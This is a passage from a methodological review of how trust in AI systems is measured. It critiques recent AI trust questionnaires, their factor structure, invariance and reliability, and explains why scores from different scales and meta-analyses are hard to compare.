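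If self-confidence and trust in the system correlate at 0.5, the correlation between trust and use falls to 0.29. If researchers also observe only a few decisions per person, so that their measure of use has a reliability of 0.5, the correlation falls further, to 0.20. Even a perfect trust scale could therefore produce a correlation not far above Patton's average.

Patton's own experiments support a role for self-confidence in how much people use automation. In the first, a simulated warehouse task, people with higher trust in the automation and lower confidence in themselves used it more. In the second, which involved detecting hostile ships, use differed between the easiest and hardest versions of the task. In the third, use depended on how demanding people felt the task was and on changes in the gap between their trust and their self-confidence.

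Trust may also show up in behaviour other than use. In the eye-tracking studies Patton reviewed, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. This figure is based on only 41 people, but the idea is plausible. Two people may use a system equally often because their job requires it, while only the one who doesn't trust it keeps checking it. One participant in the fact-checking study wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

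Both explanations can be true, and a correlation between trust and reliance cannot distinguish between them. The calculation shows only that a good scale can correlate weakly with reliance. A scale that measured, for example, how much people liked the system would correlate just as weakly if liking had the same modest effect on use. A strong correlation does not prove that a scale is good, because a questionnaire about intentions might predict behaviour better than one about trust.

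Studies that compare trust with behaviour would benefit from better-matched measures. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression and reliance as something people decide case by case. They add that a person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without judging its advice. A single rating at the end of an experiment is therefore a poor match for 20 separate decisions. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead asked about trust after each decision and compared the answer with what the person did next, so each rating came before the behaviour it was meant to predict.

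Researchers could compare two trust scales by giving both to the same people before they decide whether to rely on a system, along with questions about workload, risk and self-confidence. If one scale predicted the decisions clearly better, other influences on reliance could not easily explain the difference, because they would be the same for both scales. The researchers would still need to check whether the better scale predicted decisions only because it asked people what they were about to do.

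## Trust scales written for AI systems

Many researchers still measure trust in AI with scales from before chatbots became common, and several teams have written replacements. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents the 22-item Human-AI Trust Scale (HAITS) for generative AI, which produces text or images. *Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) describes a 16-item scale for people without technical knowledge, developed with AI cancer-detection tools in mind. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents a ten-item Chinese scale. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues) presents PT-LLM-8, an eight-item scale about large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

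| | HAITS | Larasati and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | PT-LLM-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it should measure | Judgements of performance plus a social relationship | Trust, through eight factors that influence it | Positive expectations of generative AI under uncertainty | A user's estimate of a language model's qualities |
| Source of the items | Existing scales, interviews, focus groups | Earlier research, a survey, a focus group | Existing scales, interviews | A framework for testing language models |
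| Test of structure | Fresh sample of 1,426 | One sample of 300 | Fresh sample of 479 | Second half of the sample, 376 people |
| Invariance | Gender: yes. China and US: in part | Not tested | Not tested | Gender: yes |
| Stability over time | Not tested | Retest within an hour, with unclear reporting | Not tested | Not tested |
| Observed behaviour | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

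### What the items ask

HAITS has the broadest definition of trust of the four scales. Sun and colleagues combine instrumental trust, a judgement of how well a system performs, with relational trust, which grows out of social contact and emotional openness. They argue that someone who talks to ChatGPT judges both whether an answer is accurate and whether the system seems attentive. They took 63 items from existing scales, including the Jian scale, the Hoffman scale for explainable AI and scales of trust between people, and added nine from twelve interviews and two focus groups. After surveying 1,546 people in China and the United States, they kept 22 items in four groups: competence trust, affective trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk.

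Some of these items may measure something other than trust. The affective items include "AI is my close friend" and "I like using AI for chatting to relax". A programmer who depends on an assistant every day could reject both, and a lonely user could agree with both while doubting everything the system says. Respondents may agree with a benevolence item, that the AI would not criticise them in front of other people, simply because a chatbot has no opportunity to do so. The item about the AI working quickly has the lowest loading on the scale, 0.57, perhaps because people can find a system fast whether or not they trust it.

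Larasati and colleagues began with Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but the items in their questionnaire mostly ask about things that might lead to trust. They took six factors, such as reliability and helpfulness, from earlier research. A focus group of eight people suggested two more, the user's control over the system and the credibility of the institution behind it. Seven experts then rated 40 items for relevance and clarity, and the team kept 16, two for each factor.

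The team also asked nine lay people to explain the items in their own words, and found problems that statistical analysis would not have shown. In an item about "appropriate methods", some took "appropriate" to mean ethical, others took it to mean effective, and one called the word "a bit too fluid". Most read "my style" as their lifestyle, and "vendors" made one person think of food. Larasati and colleagues replaced "style" and "vendors" but kept "appropriate methods" in the final scale.

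They also kept the idea of feeling a sense of loss if the app became unavailable, although respondents in their first survey had rated it the least important of 18 statements, at 3.0 out of 7. A single item in the final scale combines this feeling with finding that the system suits one's preference, so a person who likes the system but wouldn't miss it has no accurate answer to give.

PT-LLM-8 has a different problem. Its wording conflicts with its purpose, which is to measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. Yankouskaya and colleagues took the qualities from TrustLLM, a framework that uses benchmark tests to assess language models for truthfulness, safety, fairness and similar properties, and wrote one item for each. They replaced "machine ethics" with compliance with laws because they thought users could not judge a model's ethics reliably.

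Every item begins with "I trust my primary LLM will", and in the first question respondents rate how far they trust that model. They therefore report what they expect the model to do, which is close to the usual definition of trust. An item such as "My primary LLM gives accurate information" would be a more direct question about a quality of the model.

Users also have little evidence about some of these qualities. They can see whether a model performs well across topics, but not how its maker stores their data. The average rating was 7.9 out of 10 for performance across topics and 5.9 for data security. The data security rating may reflect users' opinions of technology companies more than anything they have noticed about the model.

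### Items about wanting explanations

The Chinese scale measures three kinds of trust: instrumental (whether the tools perform well), relational (whether they show care and understanding) and "transparency-grounded". All three transparency items are conditional. One is "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs", and the other two are about explaining how the tools work and providing sources. A person who distrusts chatbots because they give no sources has good reason to agree strongly with the item about sources, which would raise that person's trust score.

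Lai and colleagues recommend averaging the three scores when researchers need a single figure. Suppose one user thinks the tools perform poorly (2 out of 5) and show no care (1), but would trust them much more with explanations (5). Another thinks they perform well (4) and show some care (3), and says explanations would make no difference (1). Both get an overall trust score of 2.67.

Lai and colleagues chose this wording because of 68 short interviews with students and teachers at a high school. Interviewees described checking answers against other sources, and one said their confidence in important information depended on having references to check. The researchers concluded that explanations and sources matter because they help people decide whether confidence is justified. They therefore wanted to measure how far people base their trust on such evidence, rather than whether they find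 the tools open. They acknowledge that people may answer conditional items differently from direct statements, and recommend testing other wordings.

Their reasoning supports measuring the demand for evidence, but not counting it as trust. Someone who insists on sources may trust the tools a lot or very little, depending on whether the tools provide good ones. The survey results also raise doubts, because higher transparency scores went with less use when the researchers used all three scores together to predict how often people used AI and for how many purposes. One would expect this if the transparency items partly captured reservations about the tools.

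On the other hand, the transparency score correlated positively with the other two, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 after allowing for measurement error. If agreement came mainly from sceptics, these correlations would be low or negative. But all ten items are worded so that agreement raises the score, so respondents who tend to agree with any statement could have inflated the correlations. Until someone tests a direct wording, researchers who use the scale should report the transparency score separately and leave it out of the total.

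The interviews also point to a gap in the scale. Interviewees often mentioned accuracy, but none of the ten items covers whether the tools' output is true. The original 14 items included two about truthfulness and deception, which the researchers removed because answers to them grouped with answers to the competence items. Removing them made the factors more distinct but narrowed the scale's coverage of trust.

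### How distinct the parts are

Other researchers have tested an older scale for AI, the 11-item Trust in AI scale that Choung and colleagues published in 2023. Its items cover competence, benevolence and integrity. After an exploratory factor analysis, Choung and colleagues combined benevolence and integrity into "human-like trust" and called competence "functionality trust". Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used the scale in *The persuasive power of large language models*, an experiment in which 403 US adults debated with a chatbot. Before the debate, participants read a paragraph about the chatbot and rated it on the scale.

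Liu and colleagues first tried to separate benevolence from integrity, but the two correlated at 0.966, sharing about 93% of their variance, so the researchers went back to two factors. Alpha was 0.94 for human-like trust and 0.95 for functionality trust, but the model's RMSEA was 0.106 with two factors and 0.107 with three, both far above the usual cut-off of 0.06.

| Scale | Factors | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
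|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAITS | 4 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.956 |
| Larasati and colleagues | 8 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.987 |
| Lai and colleagues | 3 | 0.071 | 0.040 | 0.967 |
| PT-LLM-8 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Choung and colleagues' scale, tested by Liu and colleagues | 2 | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.955 |

Much of the misfit in Choung and colleagues' scale came from two similar items, that the AI "likely cares about our well-being" and that it is probably sincerely concerned about people's problems. When Liu and colleagues allowed the errors of these items to correlate, RMSEA fell to 0.076. They made this change after seeing the data, so another sample would have to confirm it.

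The scale by Larasati and colleagues has the best fit in the table, but several of its factors are hard to tell apart. Reliability and helpfulness correlated at about 0.94, and four other pairs of factors also failed the researchers' test of distinctness. The model can still fit well because it lets the factors correlate freely. A good fit only requires the two items for each factor to belong together, and some of these items are nearly the same. For instance, both helpfulness items are about whether the help is effective and responsive. A single-factor model fitted badly (RMSEA = 0.138), so the analysis supports neither eight clearly separate scores nor one overall score.

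PT-LLM-8 also fits less well than its developers suggest. Judging by its degrees of freedom, their model lets three pairs of items have correlated errors, and its RMSEA was still 0.09. When Yankouskaya and colleagues simulated data for which this model was exactly right, 95% of the RMSEA values lay between about 0.05 and 0.08. They concluded that 0.09 could easily arise by chance, but the simulation is evidence against the model. A single score may still be a reasonable summary, since the items correlated at 0.55 on average.

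HAITS has the strongest evidence of structure, because its four factors met the usual cut-offs in a large new sample. However, some of its published reliability figures are misleading. The article gives an omega of 0.97 for the five items on benevolence and integrity, but their loadings imply about 0.81. Applying the formula to all 22 items together gives 0.97.

Good fit also does not show what the perceived risk factor measures. Sun and colleagues interpret it as distrust, which they treat as separate from trust. But its five items, four of which come from the unfavourable half of the Jian scale, are all worded unfavourably, while the other 17 items are worded favourably. The factor could therefore partly reflect wording, a problem the Jian scale may share. Sun and colleagues also found that 3.7% of respondents reported both high trust and high risk. These people may have mixed feelings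 about AI, or they may have agreed with the statements regardless of content.

Benevolence and integrity also failed to separate in other samples. HAITS items about the two form one factor. In the Chinese survey, both integrity items and two of the three benevolence items grouped with competence. Liu and colleagues' participants had only read a paragraph about the chatbot, so they had little basis for telling its intentions from its honesty, but people in the Chinese survey already knew about generative AI.

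People may not think of software as having separate motives and principles, even though they distinguish a well-meaning mentor from an honest one. The items may also be too similar to reveal the difference. In either case, a designer could not use these scales to tell whether users doubt an assistant's honesty or its concern for them.

### Countries, repeated answers and behaviour

Only HAITS has been tested for invariance across countries. Its items were equally closely tied to their factors in China and the United States, but some had different intercepts, as one KUSIV3 item did in Britain and Germany. Sun and colleagues adjusted their model for these differences, but they conclude that the scale "demonstrated measurement invariance across cultural and gender groups". This claim is accurate for gender but too strong for the two countries.

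The distinction matters because the article also compares the countries. Sun and colleagues sorted respondents into six groups by their pattern of answers. The largest group, with 54% of respondents, combined high trust with low perceived risk. The researchers report that Americans were less likely to be in this group. Part of this difference may come from the items with different intercepts.

In the second survey, Chinese respondents were also ten years younger on average and considered generative AI more important in their daily lives. The article is inconsistent about some of the smaller groups. It reports in one place that Americans were less likely to belong to a group of uncertain distrusters, and in another that they were more common in nearly every group except the largest.

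The only evidence on stability over time comes from Larasati and colleagues, who report a correlation of 0.74 between ratings given 30 minutes to an hour apart. It is unclear whether the same people gave both sets of ratings. The results section says they did, but the discussion says the team repeated the survey with a different group, which would rule out a retest correlation. Even if the same people answered twice, many could have remembered their first answers after an hour, and the researchers themselves recommend an interval of one to seven days.

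None of the four teams recorded whether people acted on an AI system's output, but three asked how much people used AI. HAITS scores correlated at 0.44 with reported frequency of use, and scores on the Chinese scale predicted it with a standardised coefficient of 0.31. PT-LLM-8 scores had no clear relation to frequency once the researchers accounted for how helpful people found the model and how competent they felt. These results are weak evidence about reliance, because people can use a chatbot often and still check everything it tells them.

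Larasati and colleagues tried to predict answers to a single question about trust from all 16 items at once. Only three items contributed significantly, and the team concluded that the scale had failed this test. That is probably too harsh, because when items overlap as much as these do, each adds little to the other 15, even if all of them predict well on their own. The eight factors correlated with the same question at 0.58 to 0.85. But that question also asked people to report their trust, so even a better result would not have shown that the scale predicts behaviour. The researchers say a test against reliance would be more appropriate.

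### Whether new scales solve the problem

Larasati and colleagues justified their scale partly by arguing that different measures of trust prevent meaningful comparisons between studies, but each new scale adds another measure. Lai and colleagues list eight measures from 2025 and 2026 that concern trust in generative AI or a closely related concept. One divides trust into eight parts, including competence, attachment and faith. Another covers only emotional trust, and a third only trust in AI as a source of knowledge. The list is a selection and omits HAITS, PT-LLM-8 and the scale by Larasati and colleagues.

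Some studies also still use older scales when newer ones exist. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) measured trust with Katase's 2021 scale, which has five items about the social benefit of AI and five about distrust of its fidelity. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* used items about online legal advice, chosen by their loadings in the original study. Those loadings were not evidence of how the items would work for health questions put to a chatbot.

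The developers reply that older scales leave out things people now expect. Sun and colleagues argue that most existing measures focus on whether a system is reliable, accurate or easy to use, but people also talk with chatbots and turn to them for comfort. Lai and colleagues add that a chatbot can give fluent answers without showing where they came from. The Jian scale has no items about sources or emotional support, so a user could lose confidence in either without a clear effect on the score.

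Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve a goal, which gives some support to this reply. Under this definition, expecting a chatbot to be warm is part of trust when someone wants comfort, but has little to do with trust when they want a program debugged. Items about warmth therefore suit only some uses of a chatbot, which is a reason to keep them out of a general average.

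In a persuasion experiment, Liu and colleagues told half the participants that the chatbot came from an American company and half that it came from a Chinese one, although everyone talked to the same model. The Chinese label lowered human-like trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation and left functionality trust unchanged, so a scale that measured only functionality trust would have missed the effect. But the label made no detectable difference to how far participants moved towards the chatbot's position.

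To justify a new scale, its developers need to show that it adds something to an existing one. None of the four teams reported giving people their finished scale alongside an established scale of trust in AI. HAITS contains several Jian items, but that doesn't show how scores on the two scales compare. A fair test of the affective items would be whether they help predict what people seeking emotional support disclose to a chatbot and whether those people follow its advice.

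Even if the items passed, researchers might not need a new scale. They could add a short set of items about warmth or sources to an existing questionnaire and score it separately. Studies would remain comparable on the shared items, and a team testing a coding assistant could leave out the warmth items.

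## What happens when results from different scales are compared

Most published trust scores are averages on a scale from 1 to 7, so it is tempting to compare a score from one study with a score from another. The comparison can go wrong even if both teams used the Jian scale, because some researchers average only its seven trust items and others average all twelve after reversing the distrust items. Scharowski and colleagues published averages for a competent chatbot and a competent self-driving car, and both rules can be applied to them:

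| | Good chatbot | Good car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven trust items | 4.57 | 4.10 | 0.47 |
| Average of the five distrust items | 2.31 | 2.90 | −0.59 |
| Average of all twelve, distrust reversed | 5.04 | 4.52 | 0.52 |

The chatbot scores about half a point higher than the car, whether both are scored on the trust items alone or on all twelve items. But suppose one team had studied only the chatbot and averaged the trust items, while another had studied only the car and averaged all twelve. They would report 4.57 and 4.52, and a reader would conclude that people trust the two systems about equally. If the teams swapped scoring rules, they would report 5.04 and 4.10, a gap almost twice as large as when both systems are scored the same way.

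The problem is worse when the items differ too. The same viewers also rated each system on a scale of trust in the particular situation, which has one version for cars and another for AI systems in general. Its answers also run from 1 to 7:

| Video | Jian trust items | Situational trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 4.57 | 5.49 | +0.92 |
| Good car | 4.10 | 4.58 | +0.48 |
| Bad chatbot | 2.00 | 2.27 | +0.27 |
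| Bad car | 2.06 | 1.52 | −0.54 |

No fixed correction converts one scale into the other. Adding 0.92 to a Jian score would work for the good chatbot but would make the bad car's score almost 1.5 points too high.

The labels on the answers may explain part of this. On the Jian scale, 1 means "not at all" and 7 means "extremely", so a 4 expresses a moderate amount of trust. On the situational scale, 1 means "fully disagree" and 7 means "fully agree", so a 4 is neutral. Someone with moderate trust in a chatbot could reasonably mark 4 on the Jian scale and 5 or 6 on the situational scale.

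### Random error and apparent disagreements

Two studies can also seem to disagree about how trust relates to behaviour when the only difference is how precisely they measured trust. Random error weakens the correlation between two measures, by an amount that depends on the reliability of both:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust measure × reliability of the behaviour measure)

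Suppose the true correlation between trust in a chatbot and use of its advice is 0.5, and two teams each measure use with a reliability of 0.7. If one team measures trust with a scale that has a reliability of 0.9, it should find a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or 0.40. The other team measures trust with a single question that has a reliability of 0.5, so it should find about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.7), or 0.30.

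If each study has 40 participants and finds exactly the correlation expected for its measure, the result from the scale is statistically significant (p = 0.01) and the result from the single question is not (p = 0.06). A reviewer who counts significant results would record that trust predicted behaviour in one study but not in the other, even though the underlying relation is the same in both.

Correcting for random error brings both correlations back to about 0.5, but it also widens their confidence intervals. For the study with the single question, the 95% interval for the corrected correlation runs from about zero to 0.94.

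The correction also needs a reliability figure that suits the study. A single question has no alpha or omega, so the team would have to ask it twice or estimate its reliability another way. A figure from someone else's study may be too high. Scharowski and colleagues found an omega of 0.95 for the trust items and 0.89 for the distrust items, calculated from ratings of good and bad systems together. If random error was the same for every video, the reliability among people who watched the same video was about 0.91 for trust and 0.81 for distrust. A team that studied one working chatbot and used the published figures would therefore correct too little.

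### Items that work differently in different groups

Even the same questionnaire, scored the same way, can show a difference in trust between groups that does not exist. Two groups with the same level of trust will answer an item differently if its intercept (the typical answer of someone with average trust) differs between them.

Suppose people trust a chatbot and a self-driving car equally, and people with this much trust typically mark 4 on the Jian scale's trust items. Two of the items still get lower answers for the car. Most people have never ridden in a self-driving car, so they rate "I am familiar with the AI" lower however much they trust it. They also take "The AI provides security" to mean physical safety for the car and data protection for the chatbot, and they judge physical safety more strictly.

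| Item | Typical answer for the chatbot | Typical answer for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust (each) | 4 | 4 |
| Security | 4 | 3 |
| Familiarity | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average of the seven items | 4.00 | 3.64 |

The false difference in this invented example is 0.36 points, about three quarters of the gap that Scharowski and colleagues found between their good chatbot and good car. The gap they found may be entirely genuine, but two items could produce most of a gap that size. A larger sample would not remove the false difference and would only make it more statistically significant.

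Different loadings distort comparisons of change. Suppose an explanation raises trust by half a standard deviation in two countries, but the items have a loading of 1.5 in one country and 0.75 in the other. Average ratings rise by 0.75 points in the first country and 0.38 in the second, so the explanation seems to work twice as well in the first.

Measurement invariance has levels, and each level permits more comparisons. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of a European survey of values, sets out the three main ones:

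| Level | What has to be the same in each group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | The structure of the answers, but not scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly changes in trust go with changes in something else |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trust |

Many scales reach the metric level but no higher, as HAITS did in China and the United States. *Measurement invariance and cross-linguistic validation of the PSS-4 in university context* reports the same result for a four-item stress questionnaire in several languages. The fit index CFI was 0.966 when loadings were required to be equal, but fell to 0.936 when intercepts were also required to be equal. The researchers concluded that average stress was not strictly comparable between the languages.

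A team in this position can still compare the effect of an explanation in the two countries, as long as the items' intercepts do not change during the experiment. An intercept that is too high in one country then raises the ratings before and after the explanation by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes the bias. This comparison does not show in which country people trust the system more. To compare averages, the team could use a model that allows for the few deviating items, as Nießen and colleagues did with KUSIV3, provided that enough other items work the same way in both countries.

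These tests can miss a bias that affects every item equally. If people in one country habitually mark every trust item half a point higher, and all the items have the same loading, the habit will appear in the model as greater trust. Items about distrust can help expose the habit, because it would raise those ratings too.

Testing for invariance also requires items that both groups answered. When two studies used questionnaires with no items in common, researchers cannot check whether a difference in scores comes from a difference in trust or from the different questions. They have to judge from the wording whether the two questionnaires measure the same thing.

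### Shared names and different constructs

The names of scales and their parts are a poor guide to this. Razin and Feigh compared the items in many questionnaires about machines and found familiar words attached to quite different ideas:

| Name | What it covers in different questionnaires |
|---|---|
| Faith | Positive expectations of technology in general; overall trust in one system; belief that a machine will cope with future situations |
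| Reliance | Belief that a system keeps to rules and norms; belief that it performs reliably; intention to use it |
| Confidence | Belief in a system's competence; intention to use it |

Reliance has a fourth meaning outside questionnaires, where it usually refers to behaviour. Two studies could report opposite results for "faith" without contradicting each other if one measured faith in technology in general and the other measured faith in the robot in front of the participant.

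It is just as common for studies to use different names for the same construct. Belief that a system can do its job is variously called competence, performance, functionality, usefulness and "cognitive trust". A reviewer who searched only for "competence" would miss much of the evidence. If one study found that explanations raise "functionality" and another found that they do not affect "competence", the reviewer might not notice that the results conflict.

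Whole questionnaires have confusingly similar names too. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* refers to the Jian scale as the Trust in Automation Scale. Körber's questionnaire, which has different items and several parts, is called Trust in Automation. Anyone who sorted studies by scale name could easily group the two together.

Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring trust: a text analysis approach*, used a computer to compare the wording of 46 questionnaires, which contained 626 items about automation, online shops and other people. They represented each word by 100 numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. They then averaged these numbers for each item and questionnaire, giving distinctive words extra weight, and drew maps that place similar wording close together.

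They also sorted the items by whether each measured a general tendency to trust, trust learned from experience with a system, or trust in a particular situation. This distinction matters for comparisons because an hour with a new chatbot can change what people think of it but will hardly change their general tendency to trust.

Such maps can help a researcher find questionnaires worth comparing, but similar wording does not guarantee similar answers. "Cheat" and "honest" fall in the same region of the word map because they concern the same topic, although agreeing with one implies the opposite of agreeing with the other. The researchers also removed words such as "system", "product" and "user" before the analysis, which makes shared ideas easier to see but hides differences in what people were asked to trust.

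### What standardising repairs

Reviewers usually combine studies that use different scales in a meta-analysis, which averages the studies' results. They first standardise each result, expressing a difference between two groups as a number of standard deviations and a relation between two variables as a correlation.

Dividing the difference between two mean scores by the standard deviation puts results from different scales in the same unit. A rise of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and a rise of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 can both be half a standard deviation. Subtracting one mean from the other also removes any constant that a questionnaire adds to every score.

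Standardising results does not make different scales equivalent. In the video experiment, the same people rated the same videos on two trust scales. The good chatbot scored 2.05 standard deviations above the bad one on the Jian trust items and 3.07 above it on the situational scale. For the cars, the differences were 1.62 and 2.82. The result of a meta-analysis that included only one of these scales would depend heavily on which one.

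Random error explains little of this discrepancy. If the Jian trust items were perfectly reliable, the difference between the chatbots would rise only to about 2.15. The difference was probably larger on the situational items because they concerned the situation that the videos had changed.

A standard deviation also depends on the people and systems a study includes. Among people who watched the good chatbot, Jian trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.27, so a gain of half a point would be a standardised effect of 0.39. Across all four videos, the standard deviation was about 1.71, so the same gain would be an effect of 0.29. A study that compares very different systems can therefore report a smaller standardised effect than a study of one system, even if ratings rose by the same amount.

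### How meta-analyses have pooled trust measures

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.20 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. They defined trust as confidence and predictability, leaving out its emotional side. But the studies measured trust in different ways: 60 used questionnaires, and 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

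An average of 0.20 is compatible with very different results for these two kinds of study. With equal weights, the average would be 0.20 if the true correlation were 0.20 in every study, but also if it were 0.25 in the 60 questionnaire studies and 0.10 in the other 30. A designer would want to know which is true, because in the second case explanations would mostly change questionnaire answers, with less effect on what researchers observe or hear in interviews.

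The published results suggest that the correlation varied between studies. Atf and Lewis calculated the average correlation twice, first assuming that all studies estimate the same correlation, then allowing the true correlation to differ between studies. The confidence interval was 0.194 to 0.214 the first time and 0.174 to 0.218 the second, more than twice as wide. This implies that the true correlations had a standard deviation of up to about 0.1. If it was 0.1, most of them would lie between zero and 0.4. Different trust measures may have caused some of the variation, but so may different explanations, tasks and participants.

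A low average also doesn't necessarily mean that explanations failed. Baltes and colleagues point out that an explanation that reveals a system's errors should lower trust. If explanations raised trust in good systems and lowered it in bad ones, the two effects would partly cancel out in the average.

*A Meta-Analysis Of Factors Influencing The Development Of Trust In Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined every factor that might affect trust, from users' characteristics to the automation's behaviour. The average effect was 0.48 standard deviations across 30 studies that compared groups, and the average correlation was 0.34 across 16 studies that reported correlations.

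The two sets of studies differ on how much user factors matter compared with automation factors. In the group comparisons, user factors had almost as large an effect on trust (0.49) as automation factors (0.53). In the correlational studies, user factors correlated with trust at only 0.16 and automation factors at 0.41. The studies may have examined different factors, so measurement need not be the cause. The overall averages of 0.48 and 0.34 don't show this difference, and a designer can't use them to decide what to change.

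A meta-analysis of trust between people shows that separating the outcomes is more informative. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) combined 338 publications that had measured trust with various scales and behavioural tests. It used a statistical model that allows true effects to differ between studies, and reported results separately for people's judgements of another person's trustworthiness and for their general propensity to trust.

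Characteristics of the person being judged correlated at 0.34 with perceived trustworthiness but at only 0.16 with propensity to trust. This is reasonable, since a colleague's expertise should affect what people think of that colleague more than what they think of people in general. Because nearly 90% of the correlations concerned perceived trustworthiness, a single average would have looked like a finding about trust in general while mostly describing trustworthiness. Other measures of trust correlated with perceived trustworthiness at 0.47 on average, which is too low to treat the measures as interchangeable.

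A model that allows effects to vary gives a confidence interval that better reflects the uncertainty, but it cannot show why the effects vary. To find out, reviewers have to compare studies that measured trust in different ways. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) includes such a comparison in a meta-analysis of 120 studies of trust in AI.

### A common model built from many questionnaires

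Razin and Feigh tried to make differently named parts of existing questionnaires comparable by mapping them onto ten common factors. They took 25 multi-part questionnaires with evidence of reliability and validity, and grouped parts with similar content, whatever their developers had called them.

The factors form a rough sequence. A person comes to a new machine with some faith in technology in general. Their first impressions then depend on how familiar they are with the machine or its maker, how much it resembles things they have used before, and how they respond to it emotionally. From these impressions, they form an idea of how well the machine understands what they want, which Razin and Feigh call a shared mental model.

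This idea supports three expectations. Affective trust is the expectation that the machine will support the person's goals, capability-based trust is the expectation that it can, and structural trust is the expectation that it will follow rules and norms while doing so. All three contribute to general trust, which influences the last factor, the intention to use the machine.

Capability-based trust appeared in 19 of the 25 questionnaires and structural trust in only nine. Two researchers could therefore use well-tested questionnaires that differ in whether a machine's honesty counts towards its trust score.

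Razin and Feigh then combined results from 15 studies that tested how such factors relate. The table shows the links closest to general trust. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after researchers account for other factors, and I² is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain.

| Relation | Sources | Partial correlation | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust and intention to use | 7 | 0.55 | 95% |
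| Capability-based trust and general trust | 7 | 0.47 | 97% |
| Structural trust and general trust | 5 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Affective trust and general trust | 8 | 0.37 | 98% |

The results for structural trust are encouraging because they were similar across five sources that used different questionnaires. Structural trust was also almost as strongly related to general trust as capability was, which suggests that researchers who measure only capability miss something relevant to general trust. The other averages are much less certain. For affective trust, the variation that Razin and Feigh report implies that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

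Much of the model has little support. Of the 29 relations Razin and Feigh examined, 15 came from a single source and only nine from three or more. Seven of those nine varied a lot between sources. For three relations, one source had the influence running in the opposite direction from the rest. Razin and Feigh acknowledge these limits and call for repeated tests with large samples.

The translation involves judgement. Razin and Feigh put "perceived ease of use" under the shared mental model, but people can find a ticket machine easy to use without thinking that it understands them. They classify the Jian scale, based on its wording, as almost entirely a measure of affective and structural trust, yet report that its scores correlate well with scales of capability-based trust. A classification based on wording can therefore fail to match how people answer.

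Baltes and colleagues doubt that research that combines earlier trust studies can succeed at present. They write that without a common definition, "true secondary research on trust is impossible". Razin and Feigh instead left the definition as open as possible. They accepted work that treated trust as an attitude, a belief, a willingness or even reliance, and looked for what the questionnaires had in common.

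Their results show that Baltes and colleagues overstate the case. Reviewers can choose a definition themselves and sort earlier measures by the content of their items, even if the original researchers never defined trust. A shared definition would not be enough to make results comparable, since two teams could both adopt Lee and See's and then write items that yield different results. But the large variation within most of the common factors supports the milder criticism that giving measures the same label after the fact does not make them measure the same thing. Reviewers can only sort measures well if the original studies published their items, and many software engineering studies of trust have no items to publish because they counted accepted code instead.

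### Making results easier to compare

Teams can prevent many of these problems by keeping a published scale's wording and answer labels unchanged. If they have to replace "the system" with "the AI", they should report the change and use the new wording for every system they compare. Otherwise, a difference in scores between two systems could come from the wording.

They should also publish every item, the scoring rule, and the average and standard deviation for each item. Readers can then calculate the average score under any rule, which would have exposed the false tie between the chatbot and the car. Readers also need the correlations between items to work out standardised effects under a different rule, because the spread of the combined scores depends on them. Razin and Feigh recommend publishing the correlations for new scales, as well as loadings and more than one estimate of reliability.

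Sharing each participant's answers to each item is better still, because researchers can use them to test whether an item has the same loading and intercept in two studies, which they cannot do with averages. Scharowski and colleagues recommend sharing data especially when a sample is too small for its own factor analysis, so that others can combine it with data from similar projects. Teams would need to record which system participants rated and remove anything that could identify the participants.

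Researchers can connect results from two different scales by giving both to the same people. The simplest method matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations above or below their scale's average. Among people who viewed the good chatbot, a 4 on the Jian trust items was 0.45 standard deviations below average, which corresponds to 5.09 on the situational scale.

Among viewers of the bad chatbot, however, a 4 was well above average and corresponds to 4.17. Applying the conversion to the wrong kind of system therefore produces an error of almost a full point. A link between two scales is only safe for systems and people like those in the linking study, and researchers should test it on several systems before using it to compare published averages. They should also vary the order of the scales. Scharowski and colleagues always presented the Jian scale first, so answering it may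 have influenced the situational ratings.
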